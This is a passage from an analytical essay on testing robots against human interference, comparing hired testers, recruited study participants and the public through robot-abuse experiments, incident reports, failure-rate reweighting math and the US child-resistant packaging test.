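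The pinning is the most instructive part. A test plan for a humanoid would surely include a push and a fall, and the robot would pass if it got up again. But its routine for standing up probably assumes that nobody is holding it down. If somebody is, the motors strain against that person's weight, which can break the gears or hurt the person. Pinning a robot while it gets up would be creative compared with a plan that listed only pushes and falls. IShowSpeed started punching after less than two minutes of streaming.

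A video from a shop in Saratov, Russia, drew more attention in September 2026 but is weaker evidence. *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed* (Guevara, 2026) describes a man who offered his hand to Syoma, a humanoid that gives customers technical advice. When Syoma didn't respond, the man pushed it, and it kicked toward him. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) reports that some viewers wondered whether someone was controlling the robot remotely. *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* (Tom's Guide) raises the possibility that the clip was an advertisement or AI-generated.

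If the video is genuine, a tester would have tried everything the man did. The robot's response is unusual, but it may not have been a kick. A two-legged robot has to move a foot quickly to catch its balance after a shove, and on a security camera that could easily look like retaliation. Because a person who has just pushed a robot is still within reach of its legs, developers who test whether a humanoid stays upright should also check where its foot goes.

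The AI Incident Database records that on June 1, 2026, a Unitree G1 performing at an amusement park in the botanical garden in Urumqi, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen and he fell to the ground. The boy had got too close while the robot was already moving its legs, and he seems to have been a spectator, not an attacker. A dancing humanoid's workspace includes everything its feet can reach, and children are the people most likely to wander into it at a public show.

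None of these humanoids seems to have been handling an object at the time, so a developer would have almost no cases to count for a Good–Turing estimate of interference with a robot's hands.

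## What recruited people do to robots

The most direct way to find out whether hired testers can replace the public would be to give both groups the same robot in the same place and compare what they do. The closest experiments, by Nishiwaki, Bartneck, Rossmy and Ouellette, instead studied recruited participants, who know they are in an experiment. Like testers, these participants have the owner's permission and know they are being watched, and many are paid. But nobody asks them to look for faults in the robot, which is what testers are hired to do.

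### One child, one robot and a student

Nishiwaki and colleagues used a Robovie-II, the type of robot that children had punched and kicked in the Osaka mall. They wanted to know whether children would obstruct an angry robot less than a calm one. To design the anger, they showed ten members of their laboratory videos of real robot abuse, asked how they would react in the robot's place, and then acted out the scenes with colleagues.

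Three versions of the robot acted angry. The furious version turned from side to side, swung its arm as if to shake the person off, and told them in a loud, high, fast voice to get out of the way. The quietly angry version looked down, swung its arm as if clenching a fist, and spoke in a lower pitch. The scolding version pointed at the person and lectured them in language slightly too hard for a child. A fourth, calm version kept asking the person to move. In an online survey, 112 adults recognized all three angry versions as angry.

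An agency recruited 24 children aged 7 to 9, and each child and accompanying parent received 14,000 yen (roughly $100). The robot broke down during one session, which left 23 children. Each child did arithmetic for six minutes and then took a six-minute "break" in another room, where the robot drove back and forth. A confederate, who was a student from the laboratory, said that the robot was on patrol, stood in its way to show how it reacted, and asked the child to try. After the child had seen the robot's reactions, the student claimed to be busy and sat in a corner. If the child was ignoring the robot at three or five minutes into the session, he came over and encouraged the child to go back to it.

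Every child went through this four times, once with each version of the robot, and no two children had the same order. The robot wore a new hat and name tag each time so that it would seem like a different robot.

The researchers counted only what happened while the student was sitting in the corner. Children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times, a drop of 37%. They did not block the quiet and scolding versions detectably less often than the calm one, and the total time children spent blocking the robot did not differ detectably among the four. Nishiwaki and colleagues think a few children hid any effect on total time by blocking every version for very long periods, undeterred by anger.

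The published F value for the number of obstructions, which measures how much the four versions differ compared with chance variation, is probably a misprint. The paper gives it as 12.696, which is much too large for the reported p-value of 0.013. The reported effect size implies an F value of about 3.9, which fits that p-value, so the finding seems sound.

Most of the children only stood in front of the robot. A few held a hand in front of its eyes, stared into its face or touched its hand, and one lay down in front of it and pretended to sleep. The paper mentions no hitting or kicking. Four children spent less than ten seconds in the robot's way over all four sessions.

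Many children also walked closely behind the robot or alongside it, which the researchers had not planned for. The robot ignored them because its software treated only a person in front as an obstruction. One child found this strange, since a person would mind being followed. A developer who had planned to test only blocking from the front would have learned about this behavior from the children, even though an adult had just shown them a different way to bother the robot.

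Thirteen of the 23 told the researchers they acted as they did because the robot's behavior made them curious or amused them, and one said they felt sorry for it but put curiosity first. The children in the mall also gave curiosity and enjoyment as their main reasons.

Nishiwaki and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may not have reproduced robot abuse, because the children might simply have been imitating the student, as children in Albert Bandura's experiments imitated adults who attacked a doll. They respond that children in the mall also tended to start abusing the robot after seeing others do it, and that most of the children in the experiment paid the student almost no attention once he had sat down.

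The comparison with the mall is weaker than it looks because children there copied other children, whereas in the laboratory an adult blocked the robot and then asked the child to do the same. A child who obeys such a request isn't misbehaving. The children's lack of interest in the student could mean that they felt no pressure from him, or that they had understood what he wanted and were doing it.

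This criticism applies less to the effect of the furious robot, because the student gave the same demonstration with every version. His demonstration may have led the children to block the robot, but it can't easily explain why they blocked the furious one less often.

### The laboratory and the mall

The two sets of children treated the same type of robot very differently.

| | Laboratory experiment | Osaka mall |
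|---|---|---|
| Who | 23 paid children aged 7 to 9 | Passing children; those interviewed were 5 to 9 |
| Alone or in groups | Alone, with an adult in the room | Mostly in groups, with no adult nearby |
| Prompted or not | Prompted by a demonstration, a request and sometimes reminders | Unprompted |
| Worst act | Holding a hand before its eyes or touching its hand | Punching, kicking, pounding its head with a bottle |

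The table doesn't establish that recruited children are gentler. The mall children had company and no supervision, both of which go with rougher behavior, and they could stay as long as they liked. Nishiwaki and colleagues studied children one at a time because they wanted to stop abuse before it spread to a group, which meant leaving out the group setting where the worst abuse usually happened.

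The mall's worst acts also came from a group of hundreds of children and the laboratory's from only 23, so the mall's would probably be more severe even if children behaved the same way in both places. None of the 23 hit the robot, but how surprising that is depends on how common hitting is. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* cites the Osaka research for an estimate that 8% of people physically abuse a robot. At that rate, a group of 23 would include no such child about 15% of the time. Yamada's recordings suggest a rate nearer one in five, which would put the chance under 1%. Both estimates come from a place where children were often in groups.

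### Told to break it

At an experimenter's request, adults have done much worse to robots than these children did. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. Milgram had told people to give a learner a stronger electric shock after each mistake in a memory task. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake.

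In the new version, at a university in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, a robot with a moving face and arms shook harder as the voltage rose, begged the participant to stop and said that its circuits couldn't handle the shocks. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue. The 20 participants were students or employees of the university and were paid five euros each. All of them went to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% of participants in the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied. The sample is small, but the result implies with 95% confidence that at least 86% of similar people would go all the way.

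Since nobody had refused, Bartneck and Hu made a more extreme request of a new group of 25 design students. Each student spent three minutes steering a small crawling robot with a flashlight. A computer then announced that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot at once, before it could pass its genes on to the next generation. These students also received five euros. They damaged all 25 robots and broke at least one piece off 17 of them.

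Students hit robots that were bad at following the light about three times as often as robots that were good at it. Yang and colleagues still cited this in 2025 as evidence that a robot's intelligence affects how destructive people are. The evidence is thin, because the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and the number of blows had no clear relationship to the number of pieces the robot broke into. Bartneck and Hu note that a student who felt sorry for a clever robot might have killed it with one hard blow to spare it pain. Nishiwaki and colleagues did not find an effect of intelligence. Children thought the scolding robot was smarter than the furious one, but its scolding didn't detectably reduce their blocking.

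A camera fault lost the sound from two thirds of the hammer sessions, so Bartneck and Hu couldn't measure how long students hesitated or how often the experimenter had to insist. Those figures would have helped to distinguish students who destroyed the robot willingly from those who obeyed reluctantly. Bartneck and Keijsers later acknowledged in *The morality of abusing a robot* (2020) that the hammer experiment may have measured obedience rather than abuse.

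In *Punishable AI*, Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020) asked for harsher punishments in steps, which shows more clearly where people balk. Twenty people, mostly students, watched a six-legged robot try to walk along a marked path and punished it whenever it strayed, supposedly to teach it. They were to scold it in the first two rounds, shine a flashlight at its light sensor in the next two, and break one of its legs in each of the last three. The robot trembled in response to light and touch, but it could not learn. The experimenter ended the session if a participant hesitated three times in a round.

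Everyone scolded the robot and shone the light at it. Three people stopped when told to break the first leg. The others continued until the robot no longer worked or the rounds ran out.

Even the people who broke the robot's legs were careful. Most spread the damage evenly over both sides, which kept the robot balanced, and eleven people said they had been reluctant because they didn't want to destroy it. A vandal who wanted to stop a robot would have no reason to choose legs that way. A developer who counted only broken legs would miss this difference, which could determine whether the robot was still walking after a second leg was broken.

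The time participants spent on each punishment is also a poor guide to their persistence, because some of them were waiting for the robot or the experimenter to show them when to stop. A passerby would have nobody to wait for, so the increase in average flashlight time, from 7.7 seconds on the first punishment to 12.5 seconds on the second, does not necessarily show growing enthusiasm.

Signs of discomfort, such as laughter, faded quickly. Of the participants on video, 68% laughed the first time they scolded the robot and 21% the second time. The first time they broke a leg, 37% laughed. Nobody laughed at the next leg, but only ten people were still taking part by then. If discomfort can fade within minutes, a tester who mistreats robots every day should soon lose most of a newcomer's awkwardness and become more like a person who never felt any.

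### A hundred dollars for a kick

In the experiments with hammers and broken legs, an experimenter insisted that participants damage the robots. In Lindsay Ouellette's dissertation experiments, an offer of $100 was the strongest inducement to kick a delivery robot.

It is unclear how often subjects actually kicked the robots rather than only saying they would. Billy Penn refers to subjects who kicked the robots, but quotes Ouellette as saying that people were "willing to harm" them. Someone who only says they would kick a robot for $100 doesn't risk hurting a foot or looking cruel in front of a researcher.

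People's reports of how they behave toward robots can differ from what they do. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) studied how recruited participants responded when they saw someone mistreat a small robot. More participants said they had intervened when the robot reacted emotionally than when it was indifferent, but more of them moved the robot in response to the abuse when it was indifferent. A developer who relied on questionnaires would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which robot people were more likely to move.

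In *From Fiction to Friction*, a conference talk with the same title as the dissertation, Ouellette (2025) reported more aggression toward robots that she had presented in a dehumanizing way. In the finished dissertation, she found that making robots more humanlike did not protect them. Both results could be correct if describing a robot as a thing makes people rougher, while giving it eyes and a name makes no difference. A developer could therefore change testers' behavior by accident by calling the robot "unit 14" instead of "Sandra" in the briefing.

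The money may matter less than Ouellette's result suggests. Bartneck and Hu's students received five euros just for taking part, and destroyed robots because an experimenter told them it was necessary. Developers may therefore be able to get testers to kick a robot simply by asking them to.

### Mistreating robots at work

Some people have mistreated robots as part of their jobs, so they resemble hired testers more closely than students in an experiment do. DVICE staff, for example, laughed while testing the Pleo dinosaur and continued until it "died", although its makers had designed it to react in ways that arouse sympathy. Several hundred viewers clicked "like" on a video of the test, according to *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*.

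People who laugh like this may still feel empathy for the robot, to judge by Bartneck and Hu's videos. Almost all the students whose recordings were usable giggled or laughed toward the end, although many participants seemed to feel bad about killing the robot, and one called it "inhumane". Bartneck and Hu compare them with a man in Milgram's experiment who couldn't stop laughing and later explained it as a reaction to having to hurt somebody, so laughter can express distress as well as enjoyment. The DVICE staff were also making a video for the public, so their laughter may have been partly for show.

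According to Bartneck and Keijsers, Boston Dynamics employees kicked the company's four-legged robot Spot in a 2015 video to show that it could regain its balance. In other videos, they used a hockey stick to knock a box out of the hands of Atlas, a humanoid robot. Many viewers considered this abusive, and the company added a notice to its videos saying that the tests do not "irritate or harm the robot".

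Interference such as knocking a box out of a robot's hands is missing from the public record, so professionals can add acts that passersby have had little chance to try. But companies made these videos to show their robots succeeding. They have little reason to publish a kick that a robot failed to withstand, so the videos are poor evidence of how hard their staff are willing to kick.

Bartneck and Keijsers took their own material from a more inventive source, a film that the video makers Corridor Digital released in June 2019. It shows people tormenting what looks like Atlas, but Corridor Digital had filmed a human performer and replaced the performer with computer graphics. The tormentors spray paint in the robot's face, sound an air horn beside its head and shoot at it. The film's makers had no expensive machine to protect and wanted to entertain an audience. Judging by their film, people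 whose job is to think of ways to torment a robot can come up with acts that few test plans would list.

### People who did not know

The participants in the gift study, *Too good to be true*, had not agreed to take part in any study. The robot, Nao, offered them a cookie, sometimes with $2 for eating it, as they walked through buildings at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The experimenter controlled the robot from a table several meters away, with his back turned, looking like a student at work. He moved the robot regularly so that people would not guess there was a study, and he excluded nine people who guessed anyway.

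No experimenter had suggested stealing Nao's cookies or pressing its power button. Most people who approached the robot were in groups, because people on their own mostly ignored it.

The paper gives no rate of abuse, but its counts allow a rough estimate. The robot made its offer to 116 people in the final sample, 388 others noticed the robot and ignored it, 21 stole cookies, and nine touched the robot, for a total of 534 people. If nobody did both, about 6% stole from the robot or touched it, and fewer than 2% touched it. If 20 recruited people were each as likely to touch the robot as these passersby, there would be about a 70% chance that none of them did. A small test could therefore show no unwanted touching even if recruitment had not changed people's behavior.

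The abuse was also mild compared with what the students in Eindhoven did. Nao is 58 centimeters tall and weighs 5.4 kilograms, so almost anyone could have thrown it off its table, but the paper doesn't report anyone doing so. Nobody stole the money either. The robot was in a university building with other people around, which is very different from an empty street at midnight, and most of the passersby were students.

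People who knew about the experiment did the most damage, but they were following orders. The people at Canterbury did less damage, but they found the power button for themselves. The children in Nishiwaki and colleagues' study also did things nobody had suggested, although they knew they were taking part in something. This suggests that whether people come up with their own ways to treat a robot depends at least as much on being free to choose what to do as on being unaware of the study.

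### What the experimenter seems to want

In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne popularized the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter hopes to find. People now often also use it for the resulting tendency of participants to do what they think the experimenter wants.

Orne had looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave them about 2,000 sheets of additions, and the experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. People also kept going for hours when he had them tear up each sheet they finished. An observer who didn't know about the instructions might have thought these people were unusually persistent or destructive.

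Bartneck and Keijsers, by contrast, argue that people are unlikely to bully a robot in a controlled experiment because they are self-conscious and want to make a good impression. In a study by Rossmy and colleagues, two participants said they had worried about what the experimenter would think of them, and one did not want to seem like "a sadist".

This is consistent with all 20 of Bartneck and Hu's participants going to 450 volts. A person who wants to please the experimenter will behave well without instructions and will press the switch if the experimenter says the study requires it. In Nishiwaki and colleagues' study, the student asked for blocking, and the children did almost nothing else.

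A paid tester has an even stronger reason to please, because an employer can offer more work. How this affects the tester's behavior depends on what the employer seems to want. Testers who are praised for every failure they find have good reason to be rougher than most of the public. If a launch is two weeks away and the engineers wince whenever the robot falls, testers may push it more gently without anyone telling them to.

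The wish to please should also keep testers close to the acts the employer has mentioned. If the employer mentions kicking, testers will kick the robot often, probably more than people on the street would. A tester might notice the power button but not press it for fear of spoiling the test. If so, the tests would overestimate how often the public does the acts mentioned and underestimate how often it does anything else.

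The robot's price is also a cue. Bartneck and Hu could let participants smash 25 robots because they were cheap kits, and they point out that nobody could afford to repeat the experiment with an advanced 200,000-euro humanoid. A tester told to do their worst to such a machine may reasonably conclude that the employer doesn't mean it.

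## The argument that hired testers cannot stand in for the public

The wish to please an employer is only one reason to doubt that hired testers behave like the public. A skeptic could combine such doubts into a general argument against relying on testers:

1. A test predicts what will happen in deployment only if its disturbances match those of deployment.
2. The disturbances a robot meets depend on people's motives, persistence and repertoire.
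3. Hired testers differ from the public in all three.
4. So the results of hired testers do not predict what will happen in deployment.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all three premises are true, because different causes can have the same effect. A protester and a curious child have different motives, but both may stand in front of a robot. The skeptic also has to claim that the differences between testers and the public are large enough to change what testers do.

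Developers often assume that their tests match what the public does to robots. Lei and colleagues call the pulling, dragging and tapping in their tests "typical of unstructured real-world environments", but nobody seems to have published the counts of public behavior that would support this claim.

### Testing for the worst

A worst-case test has to be at least as severe as deployment, but it doesn't have to resemble it. Engineers can test a bridge by loading it with water tanks that weigh more than the traffic it will ever carry. Similarly, if a robot stays upright when testers shove it harder than any pedestrian could, the developer doesn't need to know how hard or how often pedestrians shove.

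But "at least as severe" is clear only when disturbances can be ranked on one scale, like weights on a bridge, and a shove, a coat over the camera and a trip into a canal can't be. Even within one kind of act, more force isn't always worse for the robot. For example, a robot arm might stop safely whenever it detects a strong collision. A light, steady lean wouldn't trigger the stop, so the arm would drift off course and drop the cup, but a tester who tried only hard shoves would pass the arm.

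A worst-case test is also less useful when the robot fails, and every sidewalk robot will fail if someone throws it into a canal. The developer then needs to know how often that will happen, and *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that a search for failures doesn't reveal this. According to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), the quickest way to make a system fail is to repeat the single most damaging input. A tester who did this would keep throwing the robot into the canal and learn nothing about blocked paths.

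### Correcting the proportions

A test with the wrong mix of disturbances can still predict deployment if the developer knows how the mix is wrong. When someone interferes with a robot in deployment, the expected failure rate is

sum over all acts a of p(a) × f(a),

where p(a) is the share of the public's acts that are of kind a, and f(a) is how often the robot fails under that kind of act. Testers perform the same acts in different shares, q(a). Since f(a) doesn't depend on how often anyone performs the act, the developer can measure it with testers and then replace their shares with the public's.

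Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Act | Public's share (p) | Testers' share (q) | Failure rate (f) | p × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Pushing | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| Covering a sensor | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The last column adds up to a deployment failure rate of 9.1%. In 100 rollouts, the testers would block the robot 50 times and see one failure, and push it 50 times and see ten, for a raw failure rate of 11%. To correct this, the developer multiplies each failure by p/q, which is 1.6 for blocking and 0.3 for pushing. The corrected rate is (1 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.3) / 100 = 4.6%.

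The correction has made the estimate worse, because the raw result of 11% was closer to the true rate of 9.1%. The raw result was close only because the testers' extra pushing happened to make up for the covering they never tried. Suppose the engineers improve the robot's balance so that it fails under only 2% of pushes. The raw test result drops from 11% to 2%, but the failure rate in deployment drops only from 9.1% to 6.4%.

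According to Uesato and colleagues, the correction works only if testers sometimes perform every act that the public performs and that can make the robot fail. Covering a sensor violates this condition because testers never do it. It makes up only one in twenty of the public's acts but causes almost half of the failures.

A 90% failure rate with a covered sensor is plausible for a robot arm. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a collection of simulated environments for testing robots, covering the wrist camera cut the success rate of a manipulation policy called π0.5 to 2%, and covering the external camera cut it to 20%. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported a more optimistic result in *RoboChallenge*, which describes an online service for testing policies on real robots. They altered camera images by hand and found that the policies' outputs stayed much the same. But they used a single moment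 from a typical run, so their check doesn't show whether a robot could finish a task with a covered camera.

When testers have left out some acts, the developer can still calculate a range for the failure rate in deployment. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study how to use data collected under one way of choosing actions to predict the results of another. They separate the part of the answer that the data covers from the part it doesn't, and put limits on the second. In the example, the robot might never fail when someone covers a sensor, or it might always fail, so the failure rate is between 4.6% and 9.6%. The width of the range equals the share of the public's acts that testers never tried, which is 5% here. If that share were 30%, the range would be too wide to be much use. For acts that nobody has thought of, the developer would have to estimate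 the share, perhaps with the Good–Turing method.

Khan and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. Suppose a robot fails 20% of the time when testers push it with 100 newtons, the most force they tried, and the developer assumes that each further 10 newtons changes the rate by at most 5 percentage points. A push of 120 newtons should then cause failure 10% to 30% of the time. This assumption is risky for a robot that can tip over, because one that recovers from every push of 100 newtons may fall at 105. The developer also can't use push tests to predict what happens when someone covers a camera.

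If testers do perform every act, a test that deliberately departs from the public's mix of acts can predict deployment better than one that copies it. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when each act's share of the test is proportional to p times the square root of f. In the example, the shares are 50% blocking, 29% pushing and 21% covering, so testers would cover the sensor about four times as often as the public does. Over 100 rollouts, the standard error would be about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for a test that copied the public's mix. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends a similar procedure, in which engineers find where failures are likely, concentrate their tests there, and calculate the overall probability.

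All of this requires knowing p, which observers could estimate by following robots, as the students in San José did. If one act in twenty is covering a sensor, an observer has to record 59 acts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Company logs and viral videos contain more acts, but each source leaves out different ones.

### Two identical kicks

A robot's sensors register forces and blocked views, but not motives. Suppose a hired tester kicks a delivery robot, a drunk passerby later kicks it in the same place, equally hard, and the robot's cameras and motion sensors record exactly the same thing both times. The software has no other information about the kicks, so apart from any randomness built into it, it will respond to both in the same way. The kicker's motive therefore makes no difference to how the robot responds to the kick itself.

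In the minute after the first kick, the tester steps back, watches the robot steady itself and writes down a pass, while the passerby hears friends laughing and kicks it again before it has settled. He might also sit on it, or lose his balance and fall in front of its wheels. In the Philadelphia incident that Chebanenko reported, the fall came on the second kick, so a tester who stopped after one would have missed both the fall and the rescue.

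Suppose the first kick topples the robot 10% of the time, whether it comes from a hired tester or a drunk passerby. Testers kick only once, so they measure a 10% failure rate. But if the robot stays up, 40% of drunk passersby kick it again, and the second kick topples it half the time because the robot is still off balance. The robot's failure rate with drunk passersby is therefore 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 28%.

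A developer could effectively test how a robot handles two kicks by telling a tester to kick it twice. But a script fixes the tester's next act in advance, whereas a passerby's next act can depend on how the robot responds, as it did for the children who met Nishiwaki's furious robot.

Some researchers have begun to simulate people who react. The benchmark in *Tripwire* (2026) puts a simulated person in a kitchen with a robot doing chores. It combines 42 tasks with four types of disturbance, for 168 scenes. In 113 of them, the person's assigned place is within 0.9 meters of somewhere the robot goes when it does the task alone. This is a better model of an encounter than a single push. But the programmers decide how the person reacts, so to make the simulation realistic they would already have to know how the public reacts. The benchmark also counts an episode as a success only if the person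 and the robot never touch, so a robot that took a kick and carried on would fail.

Correcting the proportions of whole encounters is also much harder than correcting those of single kicks. Suppose an encounter consists of ten acts, and testers are equally likely to block or push each time. They will block all ten times in about one encounter in 1,024. The public in the earlier example would do so in about one in nine, if each act were independent. The corrected estimate therefore counts a tester's encounter with ten blocks about 110 times. If the testers produce one, it dominates the result, and if they don't, the estimate omits the most common kind of public encounter. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing methods of this kind don't scale to long sequences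 of decisions. They developed one that chooses each disturbance according to the system's current state, and it gave more accurate estimates on four test problems.

What happens before a kick also matters. A robot passes the test if it continues along its route after a tester kicks it. But Li Gordon-Washington kicked a robot because it had bumped into her, so continuing was the wrong response.

### What testers know

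Testers may be better than the public at making robots fail, especially if they have watched earlier versions of the robot fall. Uesato and colleagues used the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of a simulated humanoid to train a program to predict which starting poses would make the finished version fall. The median number of attempts needed to make it fall was 33 with the program and about 110,000 with poses chosen at random. Passersby who know nothing about a robot are more like the random search, though a large fleet will eventually meet that many of them.

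The program worked because the finished humanoid fell in much the same ways as its predecessors. Human intuition about a robot's weak points can be quite wrong. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that had learned to pick up and place objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. Moving the table a few centimeters up or down cut the arm's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing unusually close made almost no difference. One might expect the opposite, because the demonstrations had varied the positions of the objects, and a tester relying on that intuition would have concentrated on people standing close to the robot.

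Testers can also use their knowledge to help the robot. Yakefu and colleagues had three groups of people test the same policies on two tasks. The testers only had to set out the objects and supervise each run. One group had collected the robot's training data, another had never seen the task before, and the third had created the policies and wanted them to do well. The creators got better results because they watched where the robot succeeded and then moved the objects toward those places, in a way that looked random. The newcomers' results were unstable because they sometimes chose an easy or hard position by accident. Testers hired to push a robot can presumably influence the result even more, since they choose when to push.

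Testers also seldom get to invent their own ways of disrupting the robot. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), they must move a trash bin to five different poses as the gripper approaches its lid, or move a decorative knot to five positions just before the robot picks it up. In one of Mao and colleagues' tests, a person moves a product to another spot on the same shelf level and lets go. A shopper might hold on to it or put it in a basket.

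There are good reasons for such rules. Yakefu and colleagues reported that results for the same policy could range from 0% to 100%. They made testers more consistent by overlaying a reference image on the live camera view and having them move the objects until the two matched. This makes policies easier to compare, but it also removes most of what a person could add to a test.

The skeptic is therefore right about testers as developers usually employ them, but this is partly because of how developers choose to use them. The reweighting formula requires only that testers try everything the public does, not that they resemble the public. Testers who also try many other things don't harm the estimate.

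### A public that changes

Even a test that reproduced the public's behavior perfectly could soon be out of date. Avride regards people's testing of its robots as a phase, so it presumably expects the testing to fade as the novelty does. Protest may grow in the meantime. The Inquirer (2026) reported that by May a City Council bill about the robots was waiting for a hearing and a politician named Waxman wanted their expansion to slow. In October the police arrested Carolyn Marvin. These events can't establish that curiosity has faded or that protest has become more common, but either change would alter p.

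*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues more generally that deployed robots will eventually meet situations that cause them to make mistakes, however diverse their training data, because everyday surroundings vary and change so much.

In the earlier example, suppose that after six months blocking has fallen from 80% of the public's acts to 60%, while covering a sensor has risen from 5% to 25%. The deployment failure rate rises from 9.1% to 26.7%, though the robot has not changed. But these are rates per act of interference. If acts have fallen from 100 a day to 30, failures fall from about nine a day to eight. A developer therefore has to track how often people interfere as well as how they do it.

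This objection is a stronger argument against copying the public's mix of abusive acts than against hiring testers. That mix changes over time, but the robot's failure rate under each act stays the same until someone changes the robot. A developer who has measured those rates can use new data on the mix to recalculate the overall failure rate without running another test.

People who change their behavior in response to the robot are harder to deal with. Someone who wants to stop a robot will give up acts that don't work and repeat those that do. If Avride taught its robots to steer around a person in their path, Marvin might bring a friend to help block them. A public that learned perfectly would end up repeating the most damaging act, like the adversary Uesato and colleagues describe, and the failure rate in the example would approach 90%.

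Worst-case testing is most useful here because the overall failure rate can't exceed the rate for the most damaging act, whatever mix of acts the public adopts. But the testers have to find that act. The testers in the example never covered a sensor, so they would have estimated the limit at 20%, and the failure rate with the public would have exceeded that within six months.

### Who is in whose way

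"Adversary" may be the wrong word for a person on a sidewalk, because it suggests that the robot has the right of way. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reported that a runner filmed several of Coco's delivery robots blocking a sidewalk in September 2026. Waxman noted that robots in Philadelphia share the sidewalks with outdoor seating, strollers and people in wheelchairs. PhillyVoice reports that the police who arrested Marvin were responding to a report of criminal mischief, but she maintains that her protest is lawful. People who see an attack on a robot as political may think the robot is the intruder.

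The word "adversary" can distort a test even when it implies no malice. A developer who thinks of pedestrians as adversaries will tend to count it as a success when the robot gets past them.

Suppose that in one of every ten blocked paths in the example, the person is in a wheelchair at a narrow point and can't easily move aside. The robot edges forward until they back up, then completes its delivery. The developer counts this as a success. Counting it as a failure would raise the failure rate for blocking from 2% to 11.8%, and the rate for the whole deployment from 9.1% to 16.9%. A hired tester is unlikely to report the problem, because a tester playing an obstacle isn't trying to get anywhere.

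### What is left of the argument

The premise that a test must match deployment is too strong. Testers can perform acts in quite different proportions from the public, as long as they try every act that matters and someone knows how often the public does each one. If nobody knows, the developer can still look for the most damaging act, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but not an estimate.

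The premise that hired testers differ from the public in motive, persistence and repertoire is true of whole encounters but not of single acts. A tester can measure a robot's response to a kick as well as anyone can. But to predict what happens over the next minute, the developer needs to know what members of the public do when the robot recovers, objects or falls over.

The claim that testers differ from the public in repertoire, persistence and motive is fairly accurate for current practice. The difference in repertoire is the easiest to reduce, because a developer can stop giving testers a fixed list of actions. A developer can also easily have testers continue for as long as members of the public do, but it is hard to reproduce the decision to continue. Motive is the hardest to reproduce, but it matters only because it affects what people do.

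The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that testers can establish how often a robot fails under the acts they try, but not how often the public will perform those acts or what else it will do. In the example, testers could show that at least 4.6% of the public's acts would make the robot fail, but someone would have to watch the public to learn that the testers had missed one act in twenty.

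## Tests that come closer to the public

Developers could avoid some of these gaps by recruiting testers from the public. Companies that sell aspirin, furniture polish and other hazardous household products in the United States already have small children test their packages, because the packages must be hard for small children to open.

### Children as testers

As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* starts the test with 50 children aged 42 to 51 months. 30% are 42 to 44 months old, 40% are 45 to 48 months, and 30% are 49 to 51 months. A parent or guardian signs a consent form for each child. No more than 20% of the children may come from one site, and no adult may test more than 30% of them, so no single site or tester can determine the result.

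The children work in pairs in a place they know, such as their nursery school. The adult gives them identical packages and says, "Please try to open this for me." The adult must not call the test a game or a race, or offer a reward. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) sets out the remaining steps:

1. The children have five minutes. They can stand up, get down on the floor, and bang or pry the package. They can talk about it and watch each other, but a child can't try to open the other's package. If a child gives up, the adult gently encourages another try.
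2. If either package is still closed, the adult opens a separate one in front of the children at normal speed, without explaining how.
3. If either child hasn't tried using their teeth, the adult says that they can.
4. The children have another five minutes.
5. The adult thanks them, tells them not to put such things in their mouths again if the test allowed it, and warns them never to open packages like this when they are alone.

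A package passes if at least 85% of the children fail to open it in the first five minutes, before the demonstration, and at least 80% fail over the full ten minutes. Packages of individually sealed doses have to meet only the 80% mark. With the first 50 children, an ordinary package passes at once if no more than three open it in the first five minutes and no more than five in all ten. It fails at once if 11 or more open it in the first five minutes or 15 or more in all ten. If the result falls in between, testers add another 50 children at a time, up to a total of 200. At 200, the package passes if no more than 30 have opened it in the first five minutes and no more than 40 in all ten.

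The early limits are strict because a bad package can look good by chance when only a few children have tested it. If a fifth of all children could open a package within ten minutes, there would still be about a 5% chance that five or fewer of the first 50 would do so. This calculation assumes that the children's results are independent, which isn't true if they watch each other.

The adult asks the children for a result but lets them choose the method, so they can use much of their usual repertoire. In Nishiwaki and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a student began by showing each child how to block the robot. In a robot version of the test, an experimenter could ask a pair of children to stop a robot from reaching a door, give them five minutes without suggestions, then show them one way to stop it and give them five more. Larger groups would be more realistic, because the worst abuse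 in the Osaka mall involved groups.

The packaging test reproduces children's motives less well. A three-year-old who finds pills in a bathroom isn't opening them to please an adult. This hardly matters for packaging, because a child who wants to please probably tries at least as hard. With a robot, an adult's request removes the thrill of doing something forbidden, and it encourages a child who would have wandered off after a minute to continue. The results would be more useful for finding out what children can do to a robot than for predicting how often they will do it.

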